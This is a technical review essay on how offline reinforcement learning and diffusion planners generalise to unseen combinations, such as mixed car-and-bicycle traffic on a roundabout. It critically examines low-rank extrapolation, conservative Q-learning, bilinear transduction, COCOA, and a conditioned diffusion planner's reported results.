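| x = 3 | 6 | 8 | ? |

If M₁₁ is the block of four numbers at the top left, the weights M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ are −3 and 4, so the missing entry is −3 × 7 + 4 × 8 = 11. The additive rule also gives 11, since the third row is the first row plus 4. The formula gives this value without assuming additivity, but it needs f(2, 2) = 5, the entry that was missing before. A learner that assumes less about the function needs data on more combinations.

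The formula fails when the rank of M₁₁ is too low. Suppose all eight known entries are 1. If the whole table has rank one, the missing entry is also 1. If it has rank two, the missing entry can be any number except 1. M₁₁ has no inverse in either case, and the eight entries don't determine which case is true. The second case could arise if cars get stuck behind bicycles, which affects the value only when both kinds of vehicle are present.

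Predictions can also be unreliable when the rank condition only just holds. If f(1, 1) in the opening table were 0.2 instead of 2, the formula would give 3 × 4 / 0.2 = 60. Mismeasuring this entry as 0.1 would double the prediction to 120, but would change the additive prediction by only 0.1.

Large tables of real data rarely have an exact rank. Their terms usually become less important gradually, but earlier guarantees for data with whole blocks missing required an exact rank or a sudden drop in importance. Simchowitz and colleagues prove error bounds for the gradual case, which multiply the squared error on the first block by r⁴. Ordinary training can work if the importance of the i-th term falls faster than 1/i⁴ and none of the learned terms is too weak. With enough data, a two-stage training procedure works if importance falls as 1/iᵖ for any p above 1.

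The roundabout training data don't cover the blocks these results require. With two vehicles, the data contain M₁₁ = 10 for two cars and M₂₂ = 6 for two bicycles, but neither mixed entry. A rank of one implies only that the two mixed values multiply to 60, so they could be 10 and 6 or 20 and 3. If the slots are interchangeable, both are √60, or about 7.7. This is close to the additive prediction of 8, but only because 10 and 6 are fairly similar. With 10 and 1, the rank-one prediction would be 3.2 and the additive prediction 5.5.

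With four vehicles, the first two can determine the row of a 4-by-4 table and the last two the column. Training fills two opposite corners and leaves the other 14 entries blank. No choice of rows and columns gives three covered blocks.

### Interactions that noise can reveal

Sometimes random variation in the data provides the missing information. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider data in which only one factor at a time is active, such as patients' responses to single drugs. The aim is to predict the response to a combination. Their model is

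Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ · x + hₖ(ε))

where the functions gₖ describe interactions, βₖ contains the weights of the factors, and ε is random noise. The noise is inside gₖ, whereas most statistical models add it at the end.

For example, let Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε). Compared with the baseline, where both factors are 0, the average outcome is 2.72 times as high when one factor is 1 and 7.39 times as high when both are. An additive rule fitted to the single-factor averages would predict 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44. We can detect this error from the spread of the single-factor outcomes, but not from their averages. Under the exponential rule, raising one factor from 0 to 1 also multiplies the spread by 2.72, whereas the spread would stay the same if the effects were additive and the noise were added at the end. The spread is informative because a large random ε raises Y to values that it would otherwise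 reach only when both factors are 1.

Šola and colleagues prove that data on single factors can identify such a model if the interaction part always rises or always falls with ε and some further conditions hold. The neural network they use in practice does not enforce all of these conditions. On the roundabout, the difficulty is again the design of the data, because all four vehicles change together. A simulator that added one bicycle at a time to car traffic would produce data closer to what the method requires.

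### What neural networks learn from separate factors

Even if a simple rule would give the right answer, a neural network may learn a different one. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested this with a simple task. A network received two coordinates, x and y, and had to draw an N × N pixel image with one blurred spot at the position they gave. The training set included every value of x and every value of y, but left out all spots in a square region, either in the centre or in a corner. The coordinates entered through separate neurons, so the network did not have to learn to separate them.

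The networks still failed in most of the missing region, no matter how the researchers encoded the coordinates. The networks drew several spots instead of one, some with the right x and others with the right y. Liang and colleagues conclude that the networks had memorised the training images and overlaid those that shared a coordinate with the requested position. The two coordinates were separate at the input, but the later layers mixed them.

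This task has the low-rank structure described above, because each pixel's brightness is a term for x multiplied by a term for y and so has rank one. The block formula could therefore in principle fill in the missing region, but the calculation could be very sensitive to error. Consider a pixel in the missing region that is three standard deviations of the blur from the nearest training value of each coordinate. Its brightness is about 0.011 when the spot is that far away in only one coordinate, and about 0.00012 when it is that far away in both. The formula gives 0.011² / 0.00012, or about 1, which is correct for a spot centred on the pixel. But if the estimate of the 0.00012 is too high by just 0.0001, the result falls to about 0.55. The networks may therefore fail partly because the training images show the relevant structure so faintly.

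Liang and colleagues found two remedies, one of which was to give each coordinate value its own image-sized pattern inside the network and penalise complicated patterns. The patterns then turned into stripes, each marking one coordinate. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest in the missing region. Adding them gave the lowest error in the missing region and kept the training error low.

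The other remedy was to add training images of single stripes, each showing only an x or only a y. A network trained on stripes alone drew a cross when given a new pair of coordinates, because it added the two stripes together. After it had also trained on a few spots from outside the missing region, it drew a spot where the stripes would intersect. The network could learn from the stripes what each coordinate contributes, but it needed some complete examples to learn whether to add or multiply those contributions. With both stripes and spots, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the image width N, compared with roughly N³ for spots alone.

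Liang and colleagues call the task a toy and do not claim that their remedies work everywhere. A comparable training set for the roundabout would contain some drives with only one car or one bicycle, and some with one of each. Duan and colleagues' simulator always puts four vehicles on the roundabout, so training includes neither kind of drive.

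## Value functions and conservatism at unseen combinations

Duan and colleagues argue that value-function methods fail in mixed traffic and that more data from the same simulator cannot help, so they recommend a planner that learns by imitation. Other researchers have tried to fix value functions instead, either by changing where the pessimism applies or by splitting each state into familiar parts.

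### The case against value functions

Training corrects a Q-network's output only in recorded states, and no recorded state contains both cars and bicycles. Duan and colleagues therefore conclude that the network's predictions in mixed traffic are highly unreliable. In methods that take the action with the highest Q-value, a wrong estimate can directly cause a wrong action. In actor-critic methods, a second network, the actor, chooses the actions and learns from the value estimates, so their errors can affect its choices. Neither more exploration nor a larger dataset would correct the estimates, because the training simulator never produces mixed traffic.

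However, a prediction can be right even in a state the network was not trained on. If all vehicles affect the value through the same additive function, data on each kind of traffic can determine the value of a mixture. Every network that learns from the same drives, including the planner that Duan and colleagues recommend, also lacks training in the unseen states. An argument against value functions in particular must therefore explain why they generalise worse than policies. They may do so because a value depends on everything that happens later in the drive, whereas the best action at a given moment may depend only on the nearest vehicle.

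Whether value errors affect the driving depends on the algorithm. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training never uses the Q-function in states outside the data. The Q-function's errors in mixed traffic therefore cannot affect the actor during training, and in the test the actor chooses actions without using the Q-function. If such an agent drives badly in mixed traffic, the actor has generalised badly.

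Methods that do compute Q-values during the test only need to rank the actions correctly. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of a crash, waiting is worth 0.342 and entering 0.234. If the network overestimates both values by 0.3, the agent still waits, but if it overestimates just the value of entering by 0.11, the agent enters.

The roundabout example is constructed so that the premise about exploration and data holds, but the premise rules out only direct evidence about mixtures of cars and bicycles. Drives among only cars or only bicycles, with more varied gaps and speeds, could still show how each vehicle affects the return.

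### What conservative Q-learning penalises

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the value-based method that Duan and colleagues examine most closely. A common version minimises

α · E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a_rec) − target)²]

where s is a recorded state, a_rec is the action recorded there, and both averages are over the dataset. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, with the right side of its equation as the target. The first part is the penalty, and α sets its strength. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the actions that currently look best, while the term after it raises the recorded action.

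In one state, the recorded driver always waited. The network estimates 0.342 for waiting and, by accident, 0.9 for entering. The penalty lowers the estimate for entering at a rate of 0.64α and raises the estimate for waiting at the same rate. The ordinary part of the loss keeps the estimate for waiting near its target, but the data contain no record of entering, so nothing stops the estimate for entering from falling. By the time it reaches −3, the rate has dropped to about 0.03α and the agent has long since switched to waiting.

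Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely not to exceed its true value in any state in the dataset. At each step, the penalty in effect deducts

α · Σₐ π(a | s) · (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

where π is the learned policy and β(a | s) is the share of recorded decisions in state s that were a. If the recorded driver entered 10% of the time, a policy that does the same loses nothing. One that enters half the time loses 1.78α, and one that always enters loses 9α.

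In mixed traffic this deduction is undefined, because there are no recorded decisions from which to calculate β. CQL penalises departures from recorded behaviour in recorded states. No term in its training objective directly raises or lowers the values in an unrecorded state, so those values depend on how the network generalises from familiar traffic. Kumar and colleagues deliberately restrict the penalty to recorded states because training never uses the others, but they warn that the policy may meet unfamiliar states in use.

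### Predicted and actual returns in mixed traffic

Duan and colleagues plotted the Q-values that CQL predicted in mixed traffic next to the actual returns of successful and failed drives there, with a line marking the average prediction in familiar traffic. They describe the predictions in the two settings as similar and interpret this as a sign that the network had memorised its training data.

Similar averages can also come from an additive function with interchangeable slots. In the earlier example, a drive is worth 10 among cars and 6 among bicycles, so the average value in familiar traffic is 8. The additive function also predicts 8 for two cars and two bicycles. A network that had learned such a function might still be wrong about mixed traffic, but it would have combined what it knew about each vehicle rather than memorised whole scenes. Predictions for individual scenes, such as two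 that differ only in whether the nearest vehicle is a car, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

Separating successful from failed drives also makes a perfect value function look wrong. If entering carries a 20% risk of a crash, it is worth 0.234 on average, but each attempt returns either 0.542 or −1, so the correct prediction is too high for every crash and too low for every success. A fairer test would compare the average prediction with the average return over all drives.

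The graph also needs the actual returns in familiar traffic to show whether the predictions were more accurate there. They may not have been. Duan and colleagues kept only successful drives for their offline dataset. If CQL was trained on those, its training data contained no crashes, and it may have overestimated the value of risky actions in all traffic. If only successful drives are counted, entering appears to be worth 0.542 and waiting 0.342.

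Behaviour cloning, which has no value function, crashed about as often in mixed traffic as PPO, an online actor-critic method. Poor value estimates therefore cannot explain its failures, and they may not be the main cause of the other methods' failures either. The evidence on value predictions also comes from a single simulated task, so it offers little support for a general claim about value functions.

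### Good values and poor policies

Park and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of failure in offline reinforcement learning. The value estimates may be inaccurate, the agent may turn good estimates into a poor policy, or the policy may choose badly in states outside the data. To compare the first two, they separately varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy, using eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

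The method used to turn values into a policy often affected performance more than the method used to learn the values. One common procedure imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. Another adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that raises Q, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded actions. The second did at least as well as the first in 15 of 16 settings. In one task with a simulated walking robot, the second scored 191 and the first scored 99, although both used the same value-learning method. A policy's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that its value function is poor.

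They also tested whether a Q-function is useful in the states an agent meets after training. They froze the Q-function and shifted each action that the policy proposed by a small step:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here β is the size of the step and ∇ₐQ is the direction of change in the action that raises Q fastest. Taking this step improved performance in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin, so the Q-function must have contained useful information that the policy did not use. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to better actions in unfamiliar states. This explanation conflicts with the view that value estimates are useless outside the data.

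However, their agents were in the same environments that had produced the data, and had mostly strayed from recorded paths rather than met new combinations of objects. Park and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee good actions in unseen states without more data or structural assumptions. A comparable experiment on the roundabout would train a policy and a Q-function on familiar traffic, then use each to choose the car's actions in mixed traffic. If the car crashed less often with the Q-function, the policy would be the weaker part.

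### Even and uneven pessimism

CQL's penalty can still affect unseen states indirectly, because the network uses the same weights for all states. In their 2026 paper on pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the pattern of the penalty then matters more than its size. In their test, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, but the training data cover only four positions, 90 degrees apart. They trained networks on deliberately lowered values, lowering them either in the same way at all four positions or differently at each, and tested the networks on other positions.

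| Largest reduction in value | Test return, same pattern everywhere | Test return, different patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

A reduction of 10 did no harm when the pattern was the same everywhere, although the highest possible return is only about 1. With different patterns, the same reduction halved even the return in training. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks can generalise perfectly under pessimism of any size, provided that the pessimism is even and the best actions stay far enough ahead of the rest. They also construct cases in which mild but uneven pessimism does worse than heavy but even pessimism.

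Pessimism easily becomes uneven with offline data, because the penalty depends on which actions the driver happened to take in each situation. If a driver often entered small gaps among cars but never among bicycles, CQL would lower the value of entering a small gap among bicycles but not among cars. The network might then carry this difference over to mixed traffic, as if bicycles were more dangerous.

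Weltevrede and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the policy for treating rotated copies of the same state differently. They applied it to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the best achievable value from recorded actions alone. With data of mixed quality from a single shoulder position, the penalty raised the test return from 0.34 to 0.96, while adding rotated copies to the training data raised it only to 0.68. But the designer has to know the symmetry in advance. On the roundabout, the obvious symmetry is swapping vehicles of the same kind, which never turns a training scene into a mixed one.

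Pessimism can also apply to unseen states directly. COMBO, an earlier method, lowers the Q-values of states that a world model predicts in short rollouts from recorded states. *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (Modhe, Gao and colleagues, 2023) extends COMBO by starting half of the rollouts from altered states. The extended method shifts recorded states in directions that raise or lower Q and keeps those for which the predictions of a group of models differ moderately. A large difference suggests that the predictions are unreliable, and a small one suggests that the state is nearly a copy of a recorded one. The method improved performance on several tasks and lowered the value estimates on average.

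Its benefit for mixed traffic is doubtful. Shifting positions and speeds produces new gaps but not new combinations of vehicles. Shifting the code for a vehicle's type might produce them, but the models' predictions may differ so much that the filter discards the result. Even if a mixed scene passed the filter, the agent could not learn from lower values which action is best there.

### Predicting from an anchor and a difference

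Another approach keeps the parts of a state familiar when the whole is not. Bilinear transduction, the method for which Netanyahu and colleagues use anchors and differences, predicts the output for an input x as an inner product of one vector for the difference Δ = x − x′ and another for the anchor x′:

h(x) = ⟨f(Δ), g(x′)⟩ = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + fₚ(Δ)gₚ(x′)

The functions f and g are neural networks that each output p numbers. During training, the method draws pairs of training inputs and learns to predict the output for one input from the other input and the difference between them. For a new input, it looks for a training input, called the anchor, whose difference from the new input is close to a difference between two training inputs.

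Braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, is an example of a function with this form:

(x′ + Δ)² = 1 · x′² + 2Δ · x′ + Δ² · 1

The inner product has three terms, with f(Δ) = (1, 2Δ, Δ²) and g(x′) = (x′², x′, 1). For the car at 44 m/s, the anchor is 24 and the difference is 20, so the prediction is 576 + 960 + 400 = 1,936, which is 44².

Whether the networks can learn these functions depends on the data. If every bicycle rides at 4 m/s, a difference of 20 m/s between a car and a bicycle occurs with only one anchor. That gives one equation for the three numbers in f(20), so the prediction at 44 m/s could be anything. With bicycles at 2 to 6 m/s and cars at 22 to 26 m/s, the same difference would occur with many anchors. Small differences within each group would link the slow anchors to the fast ones, and the data could then determine all three numbers.

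Netanyahu and colleagues prove an error bound under three assumptions: the true function has the bilinear form, training covers three of the four blocks formed by two groups of differences and two groups of anchors, and all p terms are visible in the block that connects them. For squared error, the bound is

test risk ≤ training risk × κ²(1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴)

Risk means average error. The number κ measures how thinly the training data cover the required blocks, M is the largest size of the true output, and σ measures how clearly the weakest term shows up in the connecting block. The bound holds only if the training risk is at most σ²/(4κ).

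With κ = 2 and M = σ = 1, the factor is 4 × 65 = 260, so a training error of 0.0001 guarantees a test error of at most 0.026. Halving σ raises the factor to 4,100. These figures are optimistic, because κ must be at least 3: the coverage condition requires κ times one probability distribution to cover the sum of three. That gives a factor of 585 with M = σ = 1, which is possible only for a function with a single term. (The paper defines the strength of the weakest term as σ² rather than σ. This is probably a misprint, since the factor would then depend on the units of measurement, but it makes no difference when σ is 1.)

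The theorem concerns supervised learning, where each training example has a correct output. Q-learning has no correct outputs to train on, because its targets are computed partly from the network's own estimates. Mixed traffic also violates the coverage assumption, because no two training scenes differ in the way that a scene with four cars differs from a mixed one.

### COCOA, step by step

Song, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Compositional Conservatism*, apply bilinear transduction to offline reinforcement learning. Their method, COCOA, works with existing algorithms such as CQL. It keeps their caution about actions and adds caution about states, by looking for an anchor and a difference that are both close to the data. Searching the whole dataset for them at every step would take too long, so COCOA learns to find anchors:

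1. It trains a reverse dynamics model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them.
2. From a recorded state, it runs this model backwards for a few steps. All the actions point in roughly the direction of one randomly chosen recorded action, so the path tends to lead away from the data.
3. Read forwards, the path leads from an unfamiliar state back to a recorded one. COCOA trains an anchor-seeking policy to imitate the actions along such paths.
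4. For each state s that the agent meets, the anchor-seeking policy takes one step, or in some tasks three, inside an ordinary world model. The state it reaches is the anchor s′, and the difference is s − s′.
5. The actor and the critic, the network that estimates Q, each process the anchor and the difference separately and combine them through inner products. The critic also receives the action with each part. Further network layers turn the results into an action or a Q-value.
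6. The original algorithm then trains the actor and critic with its usual objectives.

Song and colleagues tested COCOA on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They used three simulated robots with four datasets each, ranging from random movements to partly expert ones. They combined COCOA with CQL, IQL, MOPO and MOBILE. The last two learn partly from a world model and penalise uncertainty. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

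| Algorithm | Average score alone | With COCOA | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 61.6 | 64.0 | 10 of 12 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 77.3 | 3 of 9 |
| MOPO | 67.2 | 70.1 | 7 of 12 |
| MOBILE | 70.6 | 74.8 | 9 of 12 |

The gains are small and uneven. MOPO gained more than 25 points on each of two datasets with partly expert data but lost more than 20 on each of two others. Tuning may also account for part of the improvement. When Song and colleagues added COCOA to MOPO and MOBILE, they searched for the best penalty and rollout length on almost every task, but they used the published settings for the original algorithms. The CQL result is easier to attribute to COCOA because the penalty stayed the same, although the number of anchor-seeking steps varied between tasks.

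An ablation tested whether the anchor-seeking policy matters by replacing it with a search among 30 randomly chosen recorded states. The average score of CQL with COCOA fell from 64.0 to 48.4, well below CQL alone. The whole shortfall against CQL alone comes from the three datasets with partly expert data, where one score dropped from 95.0 to 15.8. On the other nine, the simpler version averaged 49.7, slightly more than CQL alone (48.7) and less than full COCOA (51.4). A bad choice of anchors can therefore ruin performance, but searching only 30 candidates is a weak alternative to the anchor-seeking policy.

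None of these tasks tests the agent on a combination held out of the training data. The agent controls the same robot that produced the data, and it meets unfamiliar states only because it moves differently. The scores may show that COCOA handles such states better, but the tasks include nothing like mixed traffic.

The theorem of Netanyahu and colleagues does not explain the gains either. It requires the output itself to be an inner product, whereas COCOA passes 64 inner products through further layers, which can combine them in ways that fail for unfamiliar values. Song and colleagues added these layers to make the networks more flexible. They also show that inner products alone can approximate any continuous function if the vectors are long enough, but this flexibility weakens the case for extrapolation because it does not restrict the output at an unseen combination. Song and colleagues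 acknowledge that the reason for the improvement needs further study.

On the mixed roundabout, COCOA would also have trouble finding a familiar anchor. Its anchor-seeking policy moves between states by taking actions, and changing lane or speed doesn't alter the mix of cars and bicycles. If the world model is accurate, an anchor for a scene with two cars and two bicycles would also contain two cars and two bicycles.

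### Later methods

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies anchors to whole tasks. In one example, a cannon's test shots had speeds of 30 to 60, but hitting the target takes a speed of 65. The method starts from the recorded trajectory at 60 and applies a change of +5, learned from pairs of other shots. It also covers new combinations of known functions, such as sin(x²) from a sine and a square. A general neural network combines the anchor with the change, so the bilinear error bound does not apply. The method works only where tasks are related in a regular way, and the paper does not study offline reinforcement learning.

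*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) stays closer to the theorem, restating the coverage assumption and the error bound for robots that learn by imitation to reach goals using camera images. It aims to learn a representation, and a way of choosing anchors, that give the actions a low-rank structure, rather than assuming that raw images already have one. That could help with vehicle kinds, for which plain subtraction works badly, but the training data would still have to cover the three blocks.

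*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) uses a bilinear actor and critic that share one set of numbers describing the current task. After training on movement in some directions, its agent could also move in directions between them without further training. This is interpolation along one factor rather than an unseen combination.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single Q-function with many local ones. For each state, their method retrieves the most similar recorded transitions and fits a simple Q-function to them. On simulated kitchen tasks, it scored 16.4% higher than the next best method. "Compositional" here refers to tasks made up of subtasks, such as walking faster and recovering from a stumble, rather than to states made up of elements. The method retrieves transitions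 only during training, so in mixed traffic the finished policy would depend on the actor's ability to generalise.

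## Imitating experts with a conditioned diffusion planner

Duan and colleagues don't use a value function. Their agent imitates successful drives, as behaviour cloning does, but it generates a short plan of future states and actions instead of predicting a single action. The plan comes from a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images.

### How a diffusion model works

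A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes each data point x₀, such as an image, with random noise ε from a standard normal distribution:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As the noise level t rises from 1 to T, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and xₜ goes from an almost intact data point to almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict ε.

To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and works back from t = T to t = 1 with the rule

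xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √αₜ + σₜ · ε

Here ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, αₜ is ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁, and σₜ sets the amount of new noise. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise.

Suppose the data are single numbers, −1 for a bicycle and +1 for a car, both equally common, and xₜ is 0.5. If ᾱₜ is 0.5, the best estimate of the original is 0.61, because xₜ could still be a very noisy bicycle. If ᾱₜ is 0.9, the estimate is 0.9998, which is almost exactly a car. The process therefore settles gradually on one of the two. An ordinary network that minimises squared error, with no information about which vehicle to expect, would output 0, which is neither. The same problem arises when an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right.

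Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) gives an estimate of the score, which points in the direction where the probability density of the noisy data rises fastest.

A conditional diffusion model receives a further input z that describes what to generate. A technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the influence of z:

ε̃ = (1 + λ) · ε_θ(xₜ, z, t) − λ · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

If the network predicts 0.3 with z and 0.1 without it, λ = 1 gives 0.5. One network can make both predictions because training leaves out z for 10% of the examples.

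### One decision in mixed traffic

The planner follows the design in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner et al., 2022), which applies diffusion to whole trajectories. A plan is a table in which each column contains the state and action for one time step. On the roundabout, it has eight columns. The network processes neighbouring columns together, which helps keep successive steps consistent.

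Duan and colleagues add the latent vector, in this case the kinds of vehicle that the agent can see. The model turns each element into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, and reads the embeddings through cross-attention. Each column of the unfinished plan produces a query q, and each element i produces a key kᵢ and a content vector vᵢ. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer passes on

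w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

so elements whose keys match the query count for more.

The model learns little about these weights from uniform traffic. If each kind of vehicle has one embedding, four cars have identical keys, so each gets a weight of ¼ and the result is the content vector for a car, whatever the query. With two cars and two bicycles, the result depends on the query. A query that matches both kinds equally gives the average of their content vectors, while one whose product with the cars' key is 2 higher than with the bicycles' key gives the cars 88% of the weight. Training still provides some variation, because a vehicle out of sight counts as a third element, null.

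Suppose the agent is waiting at the entrance to a roundabout with two cars and two bicycles. It makes one decision as follows:

1. It reads the kinds of the four vehicles from the observation and turns them into embeddings.
2. It fills the eight columns of the plan with random numbers.
3. It overwrites the state in the first column with the scene it actually observes.
4. It runs the network with and without the embeddings, combines the two predictions with λ = 1, and takes one denoising step.
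5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has taken 80 denoising steps.
6. It carries out the action in the first column, discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the next observation.

Each decision takes 160 runs of the network, whereas behaviour cloning needs one. Replanning limits the effect of wrong predictions about the traffic, since the agent carries out only the first of its eight planned actions. But that action still depends on how the network responds to a scene and a latent vector that did not occur in training.

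### Crashes on the roundabout

Duan and colleagues collected 320,000 successful drives as training data, using two PPO agents, one trained only among cars and the other only among bicycles. They then tested the planner in mixed traffic without further training. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three random seeds. The result for the large PPO network comes from Duan's thesis.

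| Method | Parameters | Crashes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 75,013 | 37.7 ± 0.5 | 7.50 ± 0.03 |
| Behaviour cloning, large network | 13.9 million | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 7.71 ± 0.3 |
| PPO | 148,998 | 36.0 ± 5.7 | 8.19 ± 0.16 |
| PPO, large networks | 27.8 million | 31.7 ± 1.9 | 8.43 ± 0.19 |
| Diffusion planner | 13.5 million | 20.0 ± 2.5 | 8.81 ± 0.2 |

The paper gives crash counts without the number of test drives, so we can compare the counts but can't calculate crash rates. The planner's advantage is large compared with the variation between seeds.

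The large behaviour-cloning network has slightly more parameters than the planner and also imitates successful drives, yet it crashes almost twice as often. So neither network size nor the removal of failed drives can explain the planner's lead over behaviour cloning. Other differences could explain it, including the diffusion process, the cross-attention, the prediction of eight steps rather than one, and the extra computation for each decision.

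The comparison with PPO is less clear. The planner learned from two specialists, while the PPO baseline is a single agent that had to learn both kinds of traffic. Larger networks alone removed about a quarter of the difference in crashes. Results for the two specialists in mixed traffic would be useful.

Keeping only successful drives may also favour the imitators over PPO. Suppose entering carries a 20% risk of a crash, waiting carries none, and the experts enter half the time. Once the crashes are removed, entering makes up 44% of the recorded decisions, so an imitator becomes slightly more cautious than the experts. But without crashes in its data, the planner cannot learn which actions lead to them, and its plans contain no estimate of risk to compare with the reward for speed.

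More seriously, the paper reports no crash counts for familiar traffic. If the planner also crashes half as often as the others in traffic of only cars or only bicycles, it may simply drive better in general. The result would then be little evidence that it can combine what it has learned about each kind of vehicle.

No baseline processes the scene object by object either. The driving network of Leurent and Mercat, which ignores the order in which vehicles are listed, would be an obvious candidate. If behaviour cloning with such a network also reduced crashes to about 20, the improvement would be due to processing objects individually rather than to diffusion.

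### Mixed teams in StarCraft

The StarCraft experiment does include familiar conditions. Duan and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and then replaced one member with a planner that had learned from the teams' successful games. In the hard scenario, every training team has a single unit type, while the test teams are random mixtures, most of them unseen in training. The table shows the share of games won.

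| | MAPPO team | Team with one planner | Behaviour cloning | Team with one random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against three, familiar | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Three against three, mixed | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Five against five, familiar | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Five against five, mixed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The last column shows that one agent can make a large difference. The planner is no better than MAPPO with familiar teams, so an advantage with mixed teams would suggest that it generalises better to new combinations. This makes the design more informative than the roundabout test.

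The differences are too small to be convincing, though. The reported improvements of 16.7% and 23.1% are relative, and amount to 7 and 6 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 300 games, 100 with each of three seeds. With that many games, chance alone gives the difference between two success rates a standard error of about 4 points, so both gains are less than two standard errors. The paper gives spreads of 0.02 to 0.05 for these results, which are labelled standard errors in the captions but are standard deviations according to the appendix. Either way, 0.02 understates the uncertainty, since chance in 100 games would normally produce a spread of about 0.05 between seeds.

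Two further results weaken the case. A table in Duan's thesis shows that the 0.32 for five against five came from a variant that feeds in the latent vector without attention. The version with cross-attention scored 0.30. It scored 0.41 with mixed teams in games of two against two, where MAPPO scored 0.44. Duan and colleagues point out that such small teams allow few combinations.

The team won less often when planners replaced more than one of its five units. MAPPO agents learn to coordinate, and each planner had learned to play only alongside MAPPO teammates.

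### What the latent vector contributes

In the maze experiment, the latent vector was a set of three evenly spaced waypoints, and the planner generated paths of up to 384 steps. Without waypoints, it produced valid paths for familiar pairs of start and end positions but failed for unseen pairs. When given a new combination of waypoints, it generated paths that closely followed them in the published examples.

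These examples show that the model can follow unfamiliar instructions. But the waypoints supply part of the solution, because someone has chosen points that a valid path can pass through. Duan and colleagues present pictures of the results rather than success rates. Raw coordinates did not work as input, so they had to expand each waypoint's four numbers (two for position and two for velocity) into 84.

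The StarCraft ablations are easier to interpret because the planner's observation already includes the unit types, and the latent vector only presents them separately. The table compares a planner without the latent vector, one that adds it to the network's encoding of the noise level (concatenation), and one that conditions on it through cross-attention.

| | No latent vector | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
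|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two, familiar | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Two against two, mixed | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Three against three, familiar | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Three against three, mixed | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Five against five, familiar | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Five against five, mixed | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The latent vector clearly helps, but at least as much with familiar teams as with mixed ones. In games of three against three, cross-attention adds 21 points in both cases. In the other two sizes, it adds more with familiar teams. This suggests that the latent vector makes the planner better in general, with no sign of a special benefit for new combinations. With mixed teams, cross-attention beats concatenation only in games of three against three.

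On the roundabout, Duan gave the planner random latent vectors instead of the true ones. Crashes rose from 19.7 to 24.3, and the average reward fell from 8.81 to 8.10, slightly below that of the small PPO network. Correct information about the vehicles therefore matters. But even with random vectors, the planner kept about three quarters of its advantage in crashes over the large behaviour-cloning network, which had 37.3, so most of that advantage must come from something else.

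Duan and colleagues also drew the future states that the planner predicts in StarCraft. From the same starting position, it predicts that units with a short attack range will cluster together and those with a long range will attack from a distance, so the latent vector evidently controls the predicted behaviour. However, both examples use teams of a single unit type, so they do not show whether the planner can predict a battle between mixed teams.

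### A lower bound on probability

Duan and colleagues support their choice of model with a theorem. It treats a state s as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. All valid states, including unseen combinations, are assumed to lie on a flat surface M with m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. Each denoising step must shrink distances at right angles to M, and it must not mix movements along M with movements at right angles to it. Under these assumptions, the probability density that the model gives to any state satisfies

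p(s) ≥ C · exp(−‖W_M(s − μ₀)‖² / 2σ_M² − ‖W_⊥s‖² / 2σ_⊥²)

W_M picks out the part of a state along the surface, and W_⊥ picks out the part at right angles to it. μ₀ is the state the model reaches if it starts from zero and adds no noise. σ_M and σ_⊥ set how quickly the bound falls in each direction, and C is a constant.

They conclude that a well-trained model concentrates probability on valid states, including those that are unseen combinations. A lower bound can't establish this, because it guarantees a minimum density at every state but allows an invalid state's density to be far higher.

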